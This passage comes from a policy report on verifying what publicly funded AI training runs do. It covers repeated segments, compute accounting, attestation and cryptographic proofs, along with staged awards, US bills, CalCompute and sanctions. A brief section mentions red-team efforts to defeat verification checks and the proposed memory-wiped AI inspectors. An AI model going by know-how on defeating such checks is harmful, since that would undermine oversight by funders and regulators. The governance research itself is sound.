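| | Share of GPU-hours | Chance of a check, 2% per job | Chance of a check, ten picks by GPU-hour |
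|---|---|---|---|
| The large run | 40% | 2% | 99.4% |
| Each small job | 0.2% | 2% | 2% |

Weighting makes a check of the large run almost certain and leaves the small jobs as likely to be checked as before. It also uses little compute. If a segment takes at most 64 GPU-hours, as it would with hourly checkpoints on 64 GPUs, repeating ten segments uses at most 640 GPU-hours, or 1.3 per cent of the award. Fully repeating 2 per cent of jobs would use 1,000 GPU-hours on average, and far more whenever the large run was selected.

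Shavit's design has the same weighting built in. Each chip saves a snapshot of the parameters in its memory at random moments, so a run that uses more chip time leaves more snapshots. Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips. In simplified form, the chance of catching a run is

1 − (1 − h × w)^s

where h is the share of the owner's chips that the run used, w is the chance that a chip saved a snapshot of it, and s is the number of inspections. With one snapshot every ten days on average, w is about 95 per cent after a month. For an owner with 1,000 H100 chips, a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP takes 243 inspections a year, but a run eight times larger takes only 29. A public funder can skip these inspections, because the scheduler already lists which chips each job used.

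Repeating a few segments works well if the group used the wrong dataset throughout, since any segment would reveal it. Smaller departures are much harder to find. The large run in the example has about 312 hourly segments. If only three of them differed from the transcript, the verifier would have to repeat about 167, more than half the run, for a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the three. Selecting jobs in proportion to their GPU-hours also leaves small jobs almost no chance of being checked, and the earlier fine-tuning example needed only a little over three GPU-hours. A funder should therefore also select some jobs for checking by subject, whatever their size.

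### Accounting for the remaining hours

Verifying the declared jobs does not show that a project ran nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate tasks. An inspector must confirm that declared work happened as described and followed the rules, and also that known machines did no undeclared work and that no hidden machines exist.

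Compute accounting is meant to detect undeclared work on known machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how an operator keeps a register of what its chips did and an inspector verifies the entries, so that together they can show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The repeated segments also help by indicating how long a job should take. If a repeat shows that 64 GPUs complete 1,000 steps an hour, a job of 312,000 steps should take them about 312 hours. If the log shows 500 hours, the verifier should ask what the chips did for the other 188 or so. Power readings can help confirm that chips listed as idle were idle.

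The accounts have to balance very closely. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips provide about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year. A gap of 1 per cent would be about 480,000 GPU-hours, enough for nearly seven runs at the old American threshold for biological models. To rule out even one such run, the operator would have to account for all but 0.15 per cent of the year's GPU-hours. Baker and colleagues therefore consider accounting based on external sensors best suited to rules that can tolerate a fairly large error.

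A funder can do better by balancing each project's account separately. A 1 per cent gap in a project of 50,000 GPU-hours is 500 GPU-hours, which is far too little to train a large model from scratch but enough for many small fine-tuning runs.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking the accounts against network traffic. A device hashes and timestamps everything that enters or leaves the cluster, and the operator later shows that the declared jobs explain all of it. The method would be useful between countries that distrust each other, but it does not address whether the declared jobs were allowed.

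### Signed reports from the hardware

In attestation, a chip signs a statement of what it is and which software it has loaded, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes an existing form of attestation that lets outsiders confirm that a chip is genuine and has the latest security updates. A related feature, confidential computing, runs a program in a sealed part of the chip and lets outsiders verify which code is running there.

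*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists what developers might prove in this way without revealing their model: that a run stayed below a compute limit, that it did not use a forbidden dataset, or that a safety test gave a particular result. It concludes that the technology still needs research before regulators could rely on it.

The verifier has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's security, which has a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security features of this kind from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip. On a university machine, where the funder already trusts the staff who install the software, attestation adds fairly little. It would be more useful with cloud credits, since the funder has no other direct view of the servers.

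### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. The verifier does not repeat the computation or need to trust the hardware. In principle, a hospital could prove that it trained its model on the dataset it committed to without revealing any scans to outsiders.

The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that an earlier system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a fairly small image-recognition network. At that rate, ten thousand steps would take about 104 days. They consider it impractical to prove every step of a large language model's training with current techniques.

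Proving a fine-tuning run takes less computation when the group trains only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) measured about 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, depending on the adapter's size. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps takes two to four days. A laptop can then check the final proof in under 0.2 seconds. The proving time might be acceptable for a few sensitive projects, but not for a group that fine-tunes a model daily.

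According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), sealed hardware is fast but requires trust in the vendor, while repeating segments of the run takes little compute but gives only statistical assurance. The table extends the comparison to the other methods.

| Method | Extra cost | Maturity in 2026 | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating random segments | Checkpoint storage; about 1% more computing in the example above | Pilots under way; no provably secure version | The computer that repeats the work |
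| Signed record of every step | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Works on models of up to 2 billion parameters | The program that signs the records |
| Compute accounting | Mostly staff time, plus sensors if the operator is in doubt | Usable with a cooperative operator | The log, and readings from idle chips |
| Attestation | Low once suitable chips are in place | On sale, but not ready for regulators to rely on | The chip's maker and its security |
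| Cryptographic proof of training | Seconds to minutes per step | Small models and adapters only | The proof system and its software |

### On a machine the funder already controls

Much of Shavit's system exists because the inspector distrusts the owner of the chips. It needs special software on each chip, a register of who owns every chip, physical inspections, and a computer both sides trust. A funder that trusts its operator can do without nearly all of this. The operator can store the hashes where users can't alter them, send the funder a copy each night, and repeat segments on the same type of chip when demand for the machine is low. IFP, an American think tank, noted in August 2026 that governments may be able to enforce rules within their own borders without any new technology, relying on the threat of legal action.

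Research code is hard to make repeatable. A student may forget to record a random seed, or a software update halfway through the project may slightly change the results. Shavit describes tracking every source of randomness as a considerable technical challenge. Operators could supply a standard training script that saves the seed, software versions and checkpoints automatically. They should also treat a failed repeat as a reason to ask questions, since untidy records will probably cause more failures than dishonesty.

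Exploratory projects are as hard to handle here as they were for the signature check, because, as *SciCheck* points out, a checking system can't require scientists to fix their training procedure in advance. The group could instead commit to each job separately, using a short program that hashes the script, settings and data when the job is submitted. A project with 200 planned runs would produce 200 dated commitments with almost no extra work. The verifier would then compare the jobs it selected with the project's original declaration and ask about any large change.

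If the funder doubts the operator, for instance because a university is checking its own staff, another centre with the same kind of chips could repeat the segments. The funder could also interview the people involved or set up a whistleblower programme. Baker and colleagues describe both methods as simple and well-tested in other fields, though of uncertain reliability. Hundreds of people work on a leading company's model, but a public project may have only four, so fewer people might report a problem.

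### When the data are confidential

Repeating a segment requires the real data, which a hospital or company may be unable to share. For such cases, Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a computer with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The group loads its files there, and the cluster checks their hashes, repeats the segments and reports only whether they passed. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system in which each side supplies a computer it trusts and the results are compared. This arrangement suits rival countries better than it suits a funder and a hospital.

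A public operator could set aside a few servers for repeating segments of training runs. The scans are usually already on the operator's machine, so repeating a segment there need not show them to anyone new. Timing matters more, because patient data often have a deletion date and nobody can repeat the run once the data are gone. The verifier should choose its segments as soon as the run ends, and the group should keep those parts of the data until the check is complete.

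If the data never leave the hospital's secure system, the hospital could repeat the segments itself while the funder's representative watches. This is weaker evidence because the hospital controls the computer. Cryptography may eventually provide stronger evidence. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer first proves that a committed dataset produced a committed model. An auditor can later ask questions about the hidden data and receive provably correct answers. Until such systems can handle large models, a funder may have to accept a supervised repeat or decline to support the project.

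### Whether the verified model is dangerous

A verified transcript shows what a group trained, but not whether the model is dangerous. If a group openly declares a dangerous project, such as the virus model described earlier, every segment will still match. To judge the danger, somebody has to inspect the data and test the finished model. The transcript makes both tasks more reliable because it shows that the group used these data and produced this model.

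Shavit suggests looking for properties such as whether a language model's training text includes code for attacking computers. Reading a random sample is enough for common material but not for rare material. Suppose that 1,000 of 10 million protein sequences are toxins. A random sample of 1,000 sequences would include at least one toxin only about 10 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

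An automatic search of the whole dataset would be better, and it needs very little computing compared with the training. The operator could compare every sequence with a list of known toxins and tell the funder only how many matched. But the search would find only what is on the list, and a match would not prove danger, because a group may have good reason to include toxins as examples of what its model should avoid. For a fine-tuned model, the search would also miss the original model's training data, which the group has often never seen.

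Capability tests measure the danger more directly. The verifier loads the model whose hash matches the one at the end of the transcript and gives it tasks based on the funder's list of dangerous capabilities. Shavit would also allow testers to fine-tune the model on a task, as in the earlier open-release case. The funder should choose the questions after the group has committed to the model, so that nobody can train it to do well on those specific questions.

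Liang and colleagues apply this order to models whose parameters are secret. The developer commits to the model, the auditor picks the test, and the developer produces a zero-knowledge proof of the score. In tests of the main components on short texts of 512 tokens, producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check each proof in under half a second. If every question needed its own proof, a test of 1,000 questions on the largest model would take about a day and a half. A funder whose operator already holds the model can usually run the test without a proof.

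This kind of proof guarantees the score, but the test itself may be bad. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so many important properties may remain hard to verify even if the security problems are solved. A high score on a well-designed test is good evidence that the model has a dangerous ability, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety, because a more skilful tester might have got a better performance out of the model. Baker and colleagues add that a rule about a test score may not capture the harm policymakers wanted to prevent, and recommend reviewing such rules as understanding improves.

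Given these limits, a funder checking a sensitive biology project would probably learn more about the danger by having two good biologists spend a day examining the finished model than by repeating another hundred segments. For a large project on a harmless subject, the main concern is that the group trained something else, so repeating a few segments may be the only check worth doing.

### A fully verifiable data centre

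In August 2026 IFP proposed that the United States build a pilot data centre whose owner could prove to outsiders what its chips were doing. Researchers have been developing the parts separately: power meters, attestation, repeated segments and AI inspectors. The inspectors are trusted AI systems that would examine secret files, answer one narrow question and then have their memory wiped. The pilot would test whether the parts work together on serious AI workloads at a reasonable cost. A new consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would coordinate the project. Intelligence agencies and other experts would try to defeat the checks.

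IFP considers none of these technologies mature, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide work on them. It expects a complete prototype to require several pilot projects. It also proposes smaller test clusters, which might cost tens of millions of dollars each, and wants NSF to fund the underlying science.

Smaller versions already exist. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a pilot on 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute that runs ordinary workloads. The system compares a signed description of each job with readings from the chips, and uses attestation to confirm which model is loaded. The institute plans its attacks on the system without showing Lucid the plan, and the results will be published even if the system fails. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes another pilot, which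 repeats computations on a rack of H200 chips.

Lucid Computing aims to use power readings to estimate the amount of computing to within 10 per cent. For a project of 50,000 GPU-hours, a 10 per cent error would be 5,000 GPU-hours, as much as a whole EuroHPC Playground award, so a funder would still want the scheduler's log. The company says nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips. It also cites Amodo's assessment that methods for repeating computations have advanced well, but that work on securing the computers that would repeat them is behind schedule and that nobody has begun trying to break such a system.

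A public funder could benefit from these projects without waiting for the full data centre. Its machines run many kinds of real research, so they are a good place to measure how often honest work fails a check. In return, the funder would get tools it could use with cloud companies and with operators it knows less well. For example, IFP suggests that companies could prove they had not trained on certain virology data, such as experiments that make a virus more dangerous. A funder could ask for the same proof from the projects it funds, once biologists had decided which data to exclude.

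## Conditions set before computing time is released

Most of the checks described so far happen after a project has started. A funder has more leverage before then, while the applicant still needs the computing time. Since 2021, researchers have proposed several conditions that funders could attach to an award, and members of the US Congress have included some of them in bills. Public programmes already do some of what the researchers suggested, though mostly to avoid waste or protect their networks.

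### More review for larger projects

In their 2022 comments on the plans for NAIRR, Heim and Anderljung recommended tiered access, with more review and stronger safeguards for larger allocations. A group asking for a small amount would describe its plans and sign an agreement to follow a NAIRR code of conduct. NAIRR would also spot-check whether projects were using the time for its intended purpose.

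A large project would go through an extended review and agree to rules on how it could publish and use the model. It would also follow the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that NIST, the US standards agency, was then preparing. NAIRR could require an outside audit or a red-team exercise, in which testers try to make a model cause harm. Another option was to give a few dozen researchers early access to the model and pay a bounty to anyone who found a flaw.

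NAIRR has most of what the bottom tier requires, since applicants describe their projects and users accept conditions of use. For larger requests, NAIRR examines the budget more closely than the dangers, because none of its review criteria covers misuse. The UK reviews large requests more fully than small ones, and its criteria for large projects include ethical or responsible research. EuroHPC checks its smallest awards only briefly. Its strictest condition, a ban on military work, applies only to the Discoverer machine, where it covers projects of every size.

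None of the three programmes appears to require regular spot checks, though operators often have the power to make them, as the University of Bristol does under its terms for Isambard-AI. A spot-check policy would also specify how the funder picks projects, what it may examine and how soon the group must reply. The checks need not take much staff time. NAIRR's pilot had served about 900 teams and educators by September 2026, so checking one in 20 would have meant 45 checks in under three years, or about nine weeks' work for one person at a day per check. Choosing projects by GPU-hours and subject, as explained earlier, would make the checks more productive.

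Heim and Anderljung suggested starting with tiers set at a fraction of the computing used to train the leading models. This would limit the extra work to unusually large projects. But with training compute doubling every six months, a boundary would be 64 times higher after three years, and a project that once needed an audit would fall far below it, despite being no safer. A funder worried about particular capabilities would do better to fix its tiers in GPU-hours and revise them when tests show what models of each size can do.

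Extra conditions are hardest on small teams, which rarely employ anyone to deal with them. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study of public computing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, suggests that facilities could require safety testing, but warns that overly restrictive conditions could deter valuable research. Tiers based on award size would largely address this concern. A start-up with 5,000 GPU-hours would do little more than it does today, and a three-month award should not be held up for a month of review. A small team with a very large award would still have substantial work to do, so the funder should supply testers rather than expect the team to find its own.

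### Small models in biology

Tiers based only on compute work badly in biology, where a fairly small model may be dangerous. *Future of Compute Review* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022), submitted as evidence to a British review of public computing, describes scientists who had built an AI system for discovering drugs. When they told it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it identified several new toxins that it predicted would be more poisonous than known chemical weapons. Changing the goal need not take much extra computing, so a rule based on GPU-hours could easily miss it.

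The same authors had already allowed for lower thresholds in some fields and stricter requirements in high-risk ones. A funder could go further and ask every applicant a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model will predict or design toxic molecules and whether the training data include viruses that infect people. Most groups would answer "no" in a minute. A "yes" would send even a 5,000-hour request to a biologist, who might approve it the same day.

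A dishonest applicant could answer falsely, but the questions would still help, because a false answer is much easier to prove than a bad intention. A careless applicant might not realise that a medical model could be adapted to cause harm, which is a reason to ask what the model could do and what it is for in separate questions.

### Ethics statements and academic freedom

Stanford researchers proposed a lighter system in *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021), about eight months before the comments on NAIRR. Most academics would receive a basic amount of computing without a review of each project. Those who needed more, or who wanted to use restricted data, would submit an ethics impact statement describing the harm their work might do and how they planned to reduce it. The resource would handle problems with other projects through a complaints process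 modelled on the one the US Office of Research Integrity uses for research misconduct.

The statement would have filled a gap at NAIRR. American universities have boards that review research on human subjects, but a project that trains a model on public protein sequences may never come before one. Under the Stanford plan, the group would at least have to write down that its model might design toxins. The rule on restricted data is also useful because it applies to projects of any size. A funder could put the most dangerous virus data on the restricted list, and even a group that wanted only 3 GPU-hours to fine-tune a model on that data would have to explain why.

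The complaints process is weaker protection because it depends on somebody noticing a problem and being willing to report it. In a team of four, that person is probably a student supervised by the principal investigator.

Ho and colleagues decided against an ethics review of every proposal, partly to protect academic freedom. They feared that a government office with vague standards could obstruct research it disliked, and that those standards could change with each administration. That risk is a good reason to keep the standards narrow. A published list of dangerous capabilities, such as designing more potent toxins, gives an official much less room for political judgement than a general test of whether research is ethical. The blueprint would also have ethics staff work independently of other agencies, and it would set a high bar for withdrawing access.

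Turning down a proposal does not forbid the research, and funders already reject many applications on scientific grounds. But a university group that can't afford its own chips may have no other way to do the work. The funder should therefore give written reasons for a refusal and let the group appeal to a second panel.

They also doubted that reviewers could foresee the problems. At the application stage there may be little concrete to review, and a group often changes its design once the work begins. The doubt applies even more to general-purpose models, whose abilities regularly surprise the people who train them. A funder can treat the first statement as a draft that the group revises when it changes its model or data. The blueprint also suggests placing ethicists inside research teams, as the US National Institutes of Health has encouraged in medicine, so that they can raise concerns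 during the work. That would suit a few large projects, but there are unlikely to be enough ethicists with the right technical knowledge for hundreds of projects.

### Identity checks on the largest users

The UK's 2023 Future of Compute Review recommended creating the AI Research Resource. It acknowledged in a short paragraph that AI projects needing a lot of compute "pose novel risks", but recommended nothing to reduce them. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues called this a missed opportunity. They wanted tiered access to the new resource, with outside scrutiny of the larger projects. They also suggested that companies report very large training runs to the government, wherever the runs took place, and perhaps one day apply for a licence.

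Whittlestone and colleagues' other main idea was to make computing providers check who their largest customers were, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. A provider might compare a customer's name with official blacklists, or investigate whether its chips could support human rights abuses. The researchers expected only a handful of customers to face these checks.

A public funder usually knows more about its users than a cloud company does, because it has a named investigator, an institution and a list of team members. But it may lack evidence that these people are who they claim to be and that nobody else is behind the application. The Stanford blueprint warned that people could pose as researchers to obtain computing time for other purposes. A call to the university's switchboard would expose many of them. Detecting a front company is harder and requires a thorough check of its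 owners and investors.

The UK now sets some conditions before giving companies computing time. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes a government programme that offers start-ups up to 1 million GPU-hours on the AI Research Resource. Companies go through due diligence and must obey the law, including copyright law. The four published selection criteria are strategic relevance, technical quality and research ambition, a plausible route to growth, and a genuine need for the computing. None of the criteria concerns misuse, although the programme's focus areas include life sciences and dual-use systems.

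The companies that receive some of Britain's largest awards therefore undergo identity checks, but as far as the published criteria show, nobody assesses what their models might do. Identity checks are useful against thieves and front companies, but they do not prevent a respectable laboratory from accidentally training a dangerous model, a risk that tiered access would address.

### Access to models instead of chips

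Some researchers need a good model more than they need many chips. In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane proposed that NAIRR offer structured access, in which people use a model through a controlled service without receiving its parameters. Researchers could spend their allocation on running or fine-tuning a model, even one hosted by a company. Most models would be easy to access, but researchers would have to apply to use the ones that were easiest to misuse.

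Verification would be much simpler if researchers used models through a hosted service. The host knows which model each person is using, can see the requests, and can refuse some of them, whereas the scheduler on an ordinary supercomputer would show only that somebody had reserved eight GPUs. A service for designing drugs, for instance, could withhold any molecule whose predicted toxicity exceeded a set level. If a researcher fine-tuned a model, the training data would pass through the service, and the host could inspect the data before the run.

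Such research could also be cheap. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that one study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, an early commercial language model, needed less than $100 of computing. The cost of training one leading model of that period, about $9.5 million, would have given every American doctoral student in AI five times as much. These prices are old, but they show that many projects could do without a large allocation.

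Structured access can't replace chips for researchers who study how training works or want to build a new kind of model. It also requires companies to offer their models, which the proposal predicted would be the hardest part. Reading a researcher's queries intrudes on their work more than counting their GPU-hours does. A historian might reasonably object to a computing centre reading every query about a sensitive archive, so the host should use automatic filters and have staff read only the flagged queries.

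The service could also host models trained by publicly funded projects. NAIRR expects projects to share their results openly, and Davies and Vipra suggest that facilities might require users to share their trained models. Sharing a model with dangerous abilities would increase the risk of harm. Hosting would let other scientists use the model while the funder kept the parameters off the internet. Someone would have to pay for the chips to run it after the award ended, perhaps for years.

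In Europe, Aitta already shows that a public computing centre can run this kind of service, though it does not replace ordinary allocations on LUMI.

### Releasing an award in stages

A funder can also divide an award into blocks of GPU-hours and release each block only after checking the previous one. None of the proposals above includes such a schedule, and no public computing programme appears to use one for safety. Programmes already do something similar for practical reasons. NAIRR's Start-Up awards let a new group test its software before requesting more time, and the UK's usage quotas spread large projects over time. To release a block, an operator only has to raise the project's limit in the scheduler.

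Suppose a start-up receives Sovereign AI's maximum of 1 million GPU-hours to train a model that designs proteins for medicines. Before releasing anything, the funder checks the company's identity, gives it a list of dangerous capabilities, and agrees where the company will keep the model. The rest of this invented schedule could look like this:

| Block | GPU-hours | Running total | Work | Check before the next step |
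|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 15,000 | Trial runs with small models | Staff compare the jobs with the declaration; a biologist examines the data |
| 2 | 85,000 | 100,000 | One medium-sized model | The operator repeats random segments; testers look for the listed capabilities |
| 3 | 300,000 | 400,000 | First part of the main run | Testers examine a saved copy of the unfinished model |
| 4 | 500,000 | 900,000 | Rest of the main run | An outside team tests the finished model and tries fine-tuning it |
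| 5 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Adapting the model to particular diseases | Testers repeat the tests; the funder and company agree how to release the model |

The first block is small enough to keep the project below the old American reporting threshold for biological models, even at the faster of the two training speeds estimated earlier. The biologist can therefore examine the data before any large run begins. If the medium-sized model is good at designing toxins, the funder has released only a tenth of the award and can discuss a different dataset with the company.

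Releasing computing time in stages is the best answer to the complaint that reviewers can't foresee what a model will do. Each stage gives them a model to test, so they don't have to predict everything from a few pages. But the medium-sized model is only a rough guide to the large one. Some abilities may appear only with more training, so the schedule repeats the tests during and after the main run.

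The checks should not leave expensive chips idle. If the main run uses 1,024 GPUs, the third block lasts about 12 days. Stopping for three days while the testers work would waste

1,024 × 72 ≈ 74,000 GPU-hours

or about 7 per cent of the award. The testers should instead take a saved copy when about 75,000 GPU-hours of the block remain. The run can then continue while they work, and the funder can release the next block before the old one runs out. The tests themselves are cheap. If the testers used 1,000 GPU-hours on each of four rounds, as suggested earlier for testing open models, the total would be 0.4 per cent of the award.

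A start-up could still suffer if an official took a month to approve the next block. The funder should promise a decision within a few days and announce beforehand what the company must show. Otherwise the company might have to compete again for the same award at each stage.

The schedule also does little to prevent misuse in small runs. The first block contains thousands of times the computing needed for the fine-tuning example described earlier, so a dishonest user could finish a harmful run before the first check. Dividing an award into blocks is worth the trouble for large training runs, especially on sensitive subjects, but it would mostly create paperwork for a 10,000-hour project.

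### The CREATE AI Act

Two bills in the US Congress would have made some of these conditions a legal duty. The *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, which never passed, would have given NAIRR a permanent basis in law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced a similar bill, the *CREATE AI Act of 2025*, in March 2025. Both bills would have required NAIRR to review applications and audit research on matters including ethics, safety and security. They also provided for structured access to models, if there was money for it. NAIRR could have set stricter access controls where the security risks were higher, a limited form of tiered access.

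The versions from 2026 leave most of this out. The Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), introduced in April, requires an application process but doesn't mention a review for safety or misuse. It focuses on research security (protecting research from foreign interference) and excludes people who work for certain foreign governments. It also directs NAIRR to encourage users to make the software they develop open-source. If that software includes trained models, this provision would push projects towards releasing them.

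In June the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) replaced the whole text of the 2025 bill. The new text requires the National Science Foundation to set policies on NAIRR's "resources" and review them for safety and security. These are the computers, data and models that NAIRR offers, so the requirement would cover a dangerous dataset in NAIRR's collection but, on the most natural reading, not a dangerous model that a project trained with NAIRR's computers.

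| Text | Safety review of applications | Audits of research | Structured access | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | Yes | Yes | Yes, if funded | Optional security tiers |
| House bill, March 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if funded | Optional security tiers |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | No | No | No | Research security; some foreign users excluded |
| House substitute, June 2026 | No | No | No | Safety review of NAIRR's own resources; safety training for new users |

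The House Science Committee approved the substitute by 29 votes to none on 25 June 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB2385*, 2025), after adding an amendment to make NAIRR's resources work together. The unanimous vote suggests that neither party saw the missing safety review as a reason to oppose the bill.

The changes between versions give some support to the Stanford researchers' worry about shifting standards. The 2023 bill's reviews covered civil rights and civil liberties, the 2025 bill removed them, and the House substitute restored them in its narrower review of resources. A list of specific dangerous capabilities would probably survive a change of government better.

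Two broader proposals would also establish NAIRR in law. One, a bill summarized by the Office of Senator Blackburn, would hold NAIRR to strict standards of privacy, ethics, scientific integrity and national security. Those standards could support a check for misuse, but the summary doesn't describe one. The other, a draft reported in Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), would also have government testbeds assess AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats. NAIRR could usefully send its most worrying models there, even if the law didn't require it.

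The National Science Foundation could add questions about misuse to its next call for applications without waiting for Congress, because it already decides what applicants must write in their three pages and how reviewers judge them. A statute would mainly make those questions harder for a later director to remove.

### California's plan for a public cluster

California is considering a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed in September, is best known for its safety rules for companies that train the largest models. Those rules cover only models trained with far more computing power than any public allocation described here could supply, but the legislature acknowledged that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further laws.

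The law's section on CalCompute sets up a consortium to design the computing cluster. The consortium's plan must advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the plan must at least foster research that benefits the public and widen access to computing. The consortium must also try to place the cluster within the University of California. The law lists safety as a goal but does not itself require a misuse review, an identity check or an audit.

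The consortium could add such conditions. *Coalition Research*, from the UC CalCompute Coalition, a group campaigning for the cluster, lists what the plan must cover, including conditions of use and a way to choose users and projects. Tiered access would fit there, and would be easier to include before the cluster has users than to impose after they have started their research. Manifund's *CalCompute framework report research funding*, a request for research money, proposes to study whether people could abuse the system and how open models might be used against the public.

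The main obstacle is money, because the law's CalCompute provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them. According to the UC CalCompute Coalition, the 14-member consortium cannot form until it does. The plan is due by 1 January 2027, but the State of California's official listing, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, shows no report filed.

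## Stopping a run and penalising a breach

Conditions on an award have little force unless somebody can act when a project breaks them. Operators can stop a job in minutes, and American agencies can exclude a person from federal funding for years. These powers work fairly well against users who divert computing time for profit, but do little about a dangerous model that somebody has already copied off the machine.

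### What operators can do

Kolev's policy for Discoverer has the most complete list of sanctions. The operator may send a written warning, cancel jobs, reduce the project's allocation, block its stored data, suspend accounts or revoke access. The operator also records confirmed misuse and may consider the record when the same investigator or group applies again. Misuse includes running tasks that do not fit the approved proposal, so the operator can act without proving that a model is dangerous. Users may ask for an explanation or file an appeal under the procedure in their call or contract.

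At Isambard-AI, the University of Bristol may suspend users if it or UKRI believes they are breaking the terms. It can halt a program, or halt or slow a data transfer, when necessary to protect the machine, other users' work or its own legitimate interests. It can end access after a material breach, or if someone's use of the machine poses a security risk to a third party. The security-risk clause might cover training a model to attack other people's networks, although it was probably written for attacks launched from the machine. The university can also sue a user's institution for the university's losses, including damage to its reputation.

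Harrison's *Terms and conditions of use of Empire AI resources* allows Empire AI, a university consortium in New York State, to end a user's access at any time without notice, and to remove data if it detects misuse or if a funding agency tells it to.

| Terms | Stopping work | Stored files | Money | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolev, for Discoverer | Cancel jobs; suspend or revoke access | Quarantine, lock or delete | No clause on recovering costs | Yes, through the call or contract |
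| University of Bristol, for Isambard-AI | Halt programs and transfers; suspend or end access | No specific power to delete | Can sue for losses | None in the main terms |
| ACCESS | Investigator, provider or awarding body may suspend or end access | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| Baskerville | Suspend users or whole allocations, without notice | No clause | Can recover the cost of an investigation | No clause |
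| Harrison, for Empire AI | Suspend or end access without notice | Remove without notice | No clause | No clause |

Acting without notice makes sense when a thief is using an account, but permanently ending an honest group's project with no appeal is much harder to justify. An operator that suspects a breach could hold the job, call the investigator and promise a decision within a few days. Someone not involved in that decision could hear any appeal.

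Stopping a job loses only the work done since its last checkpoint. A run on 64 GPUs that saves every hour would lose at most 64 GPU-hours, while one that saves every two days could lose up to 3,072. Unless the case is urgent, the operator should let the program save its work before stopping it. The operator should also lock suspicious files before considering whether to delete them, because they may be the only evidence of what the group trained, and that evidence may be in the group's favour.

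### The remedies behind an American award

When someone breaks the terms of a federal grant, the agency can withhold payment or suspend or terminate the award. It can also debar the person, which excludes them from awards across the government for a fixed period. NSF's Office of Inspector General (NSF OIG), which investigates misuse of the agency's funds, publishes examples twice a year. According to NSF OIG's September 2014 report, NSF withheld a final payment of $74,944 from a company that could not account for its grant. The September 2015 report described two scientists who had won grants with false proposals. A court sentenced them to 15 and 13 years in prison.

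NSF can stop paying for dangerous work even if nobody has stolen anything. According to the 2015 report, it terminated an award after a Connecticut university found serious breaches of the rules on human subjects, and it suspended awards to a Kentucky investigator while the inspector general looked into the safety of students.

The government can also penalise false statements. NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018) describes an investigator who forged ethics approvals for four proposals. He settled allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims on the government, by agreeing to pay more than $130,000 and to stay out of federal grants for about 19 months. He did not admit liability. An applicant who falsely answers "no" to the questions about toxins and viruses suggested in the previous section might face a similar case.

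These remedies fit computing time imperfectly, because the project receives GPU-hours rather than money. The funder can cancel unused hours instead of withholding a payment. Debarment applies to a person, so it matters less whether the award was money or computing time. To recover its costs, the funder needs a price for each GPU-hour, which it could put in the award letter. The False Claims Act covers claims for money or property, and a court might have to decide whether computing time counts as either.

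### The researcher who mined bitcoin

NSF has already used some of these remedies against someone who misused its supercomputers. One weekend, staff at an NSF-funded centre noticed unusual behaviour in a user's account, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. According to NSF OIG's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021), they cut the connection and checked whether somebody had stolen the account. The user told them that the jobs were part of his research, but he was mining bitcoin, a digital currency earned by running large numbers of calculations.

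The centre warned the other NSF supercomputing centres, and one of them found that the same user had been mining there too. Both centres stopped his jobs and froze his accounts and those of his whole research group. His home institution then searched its own computers and found that he had used them to mine another currency, Litecoin.

He had produced about 78 bitcoins with computing time that cost more than $152,000. The coins were worth only $8,000 to $10,000, according to NSF OIG's March 2014 report. He said he had been testing the computers, but neither university had authorised any tests. NSF suspended him from awards across the federal government while the investigation continued.

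The inspector general found too little evidence for a criminal prosecution. In September 2014 the office recommended that NSF debar him for three years, recover the cost of the computing and take the bitcoins. NSF proposed debarment but eventually reached an agreement in which he accepted an 18-month exclusion and 100 hours of community service. Neither published account of the agreement mentions repayment of the $152,000. The price of bitcoin rose so much that NSF later received almost $820,000 from an auction of the coins, more than five times the cost of the computing.

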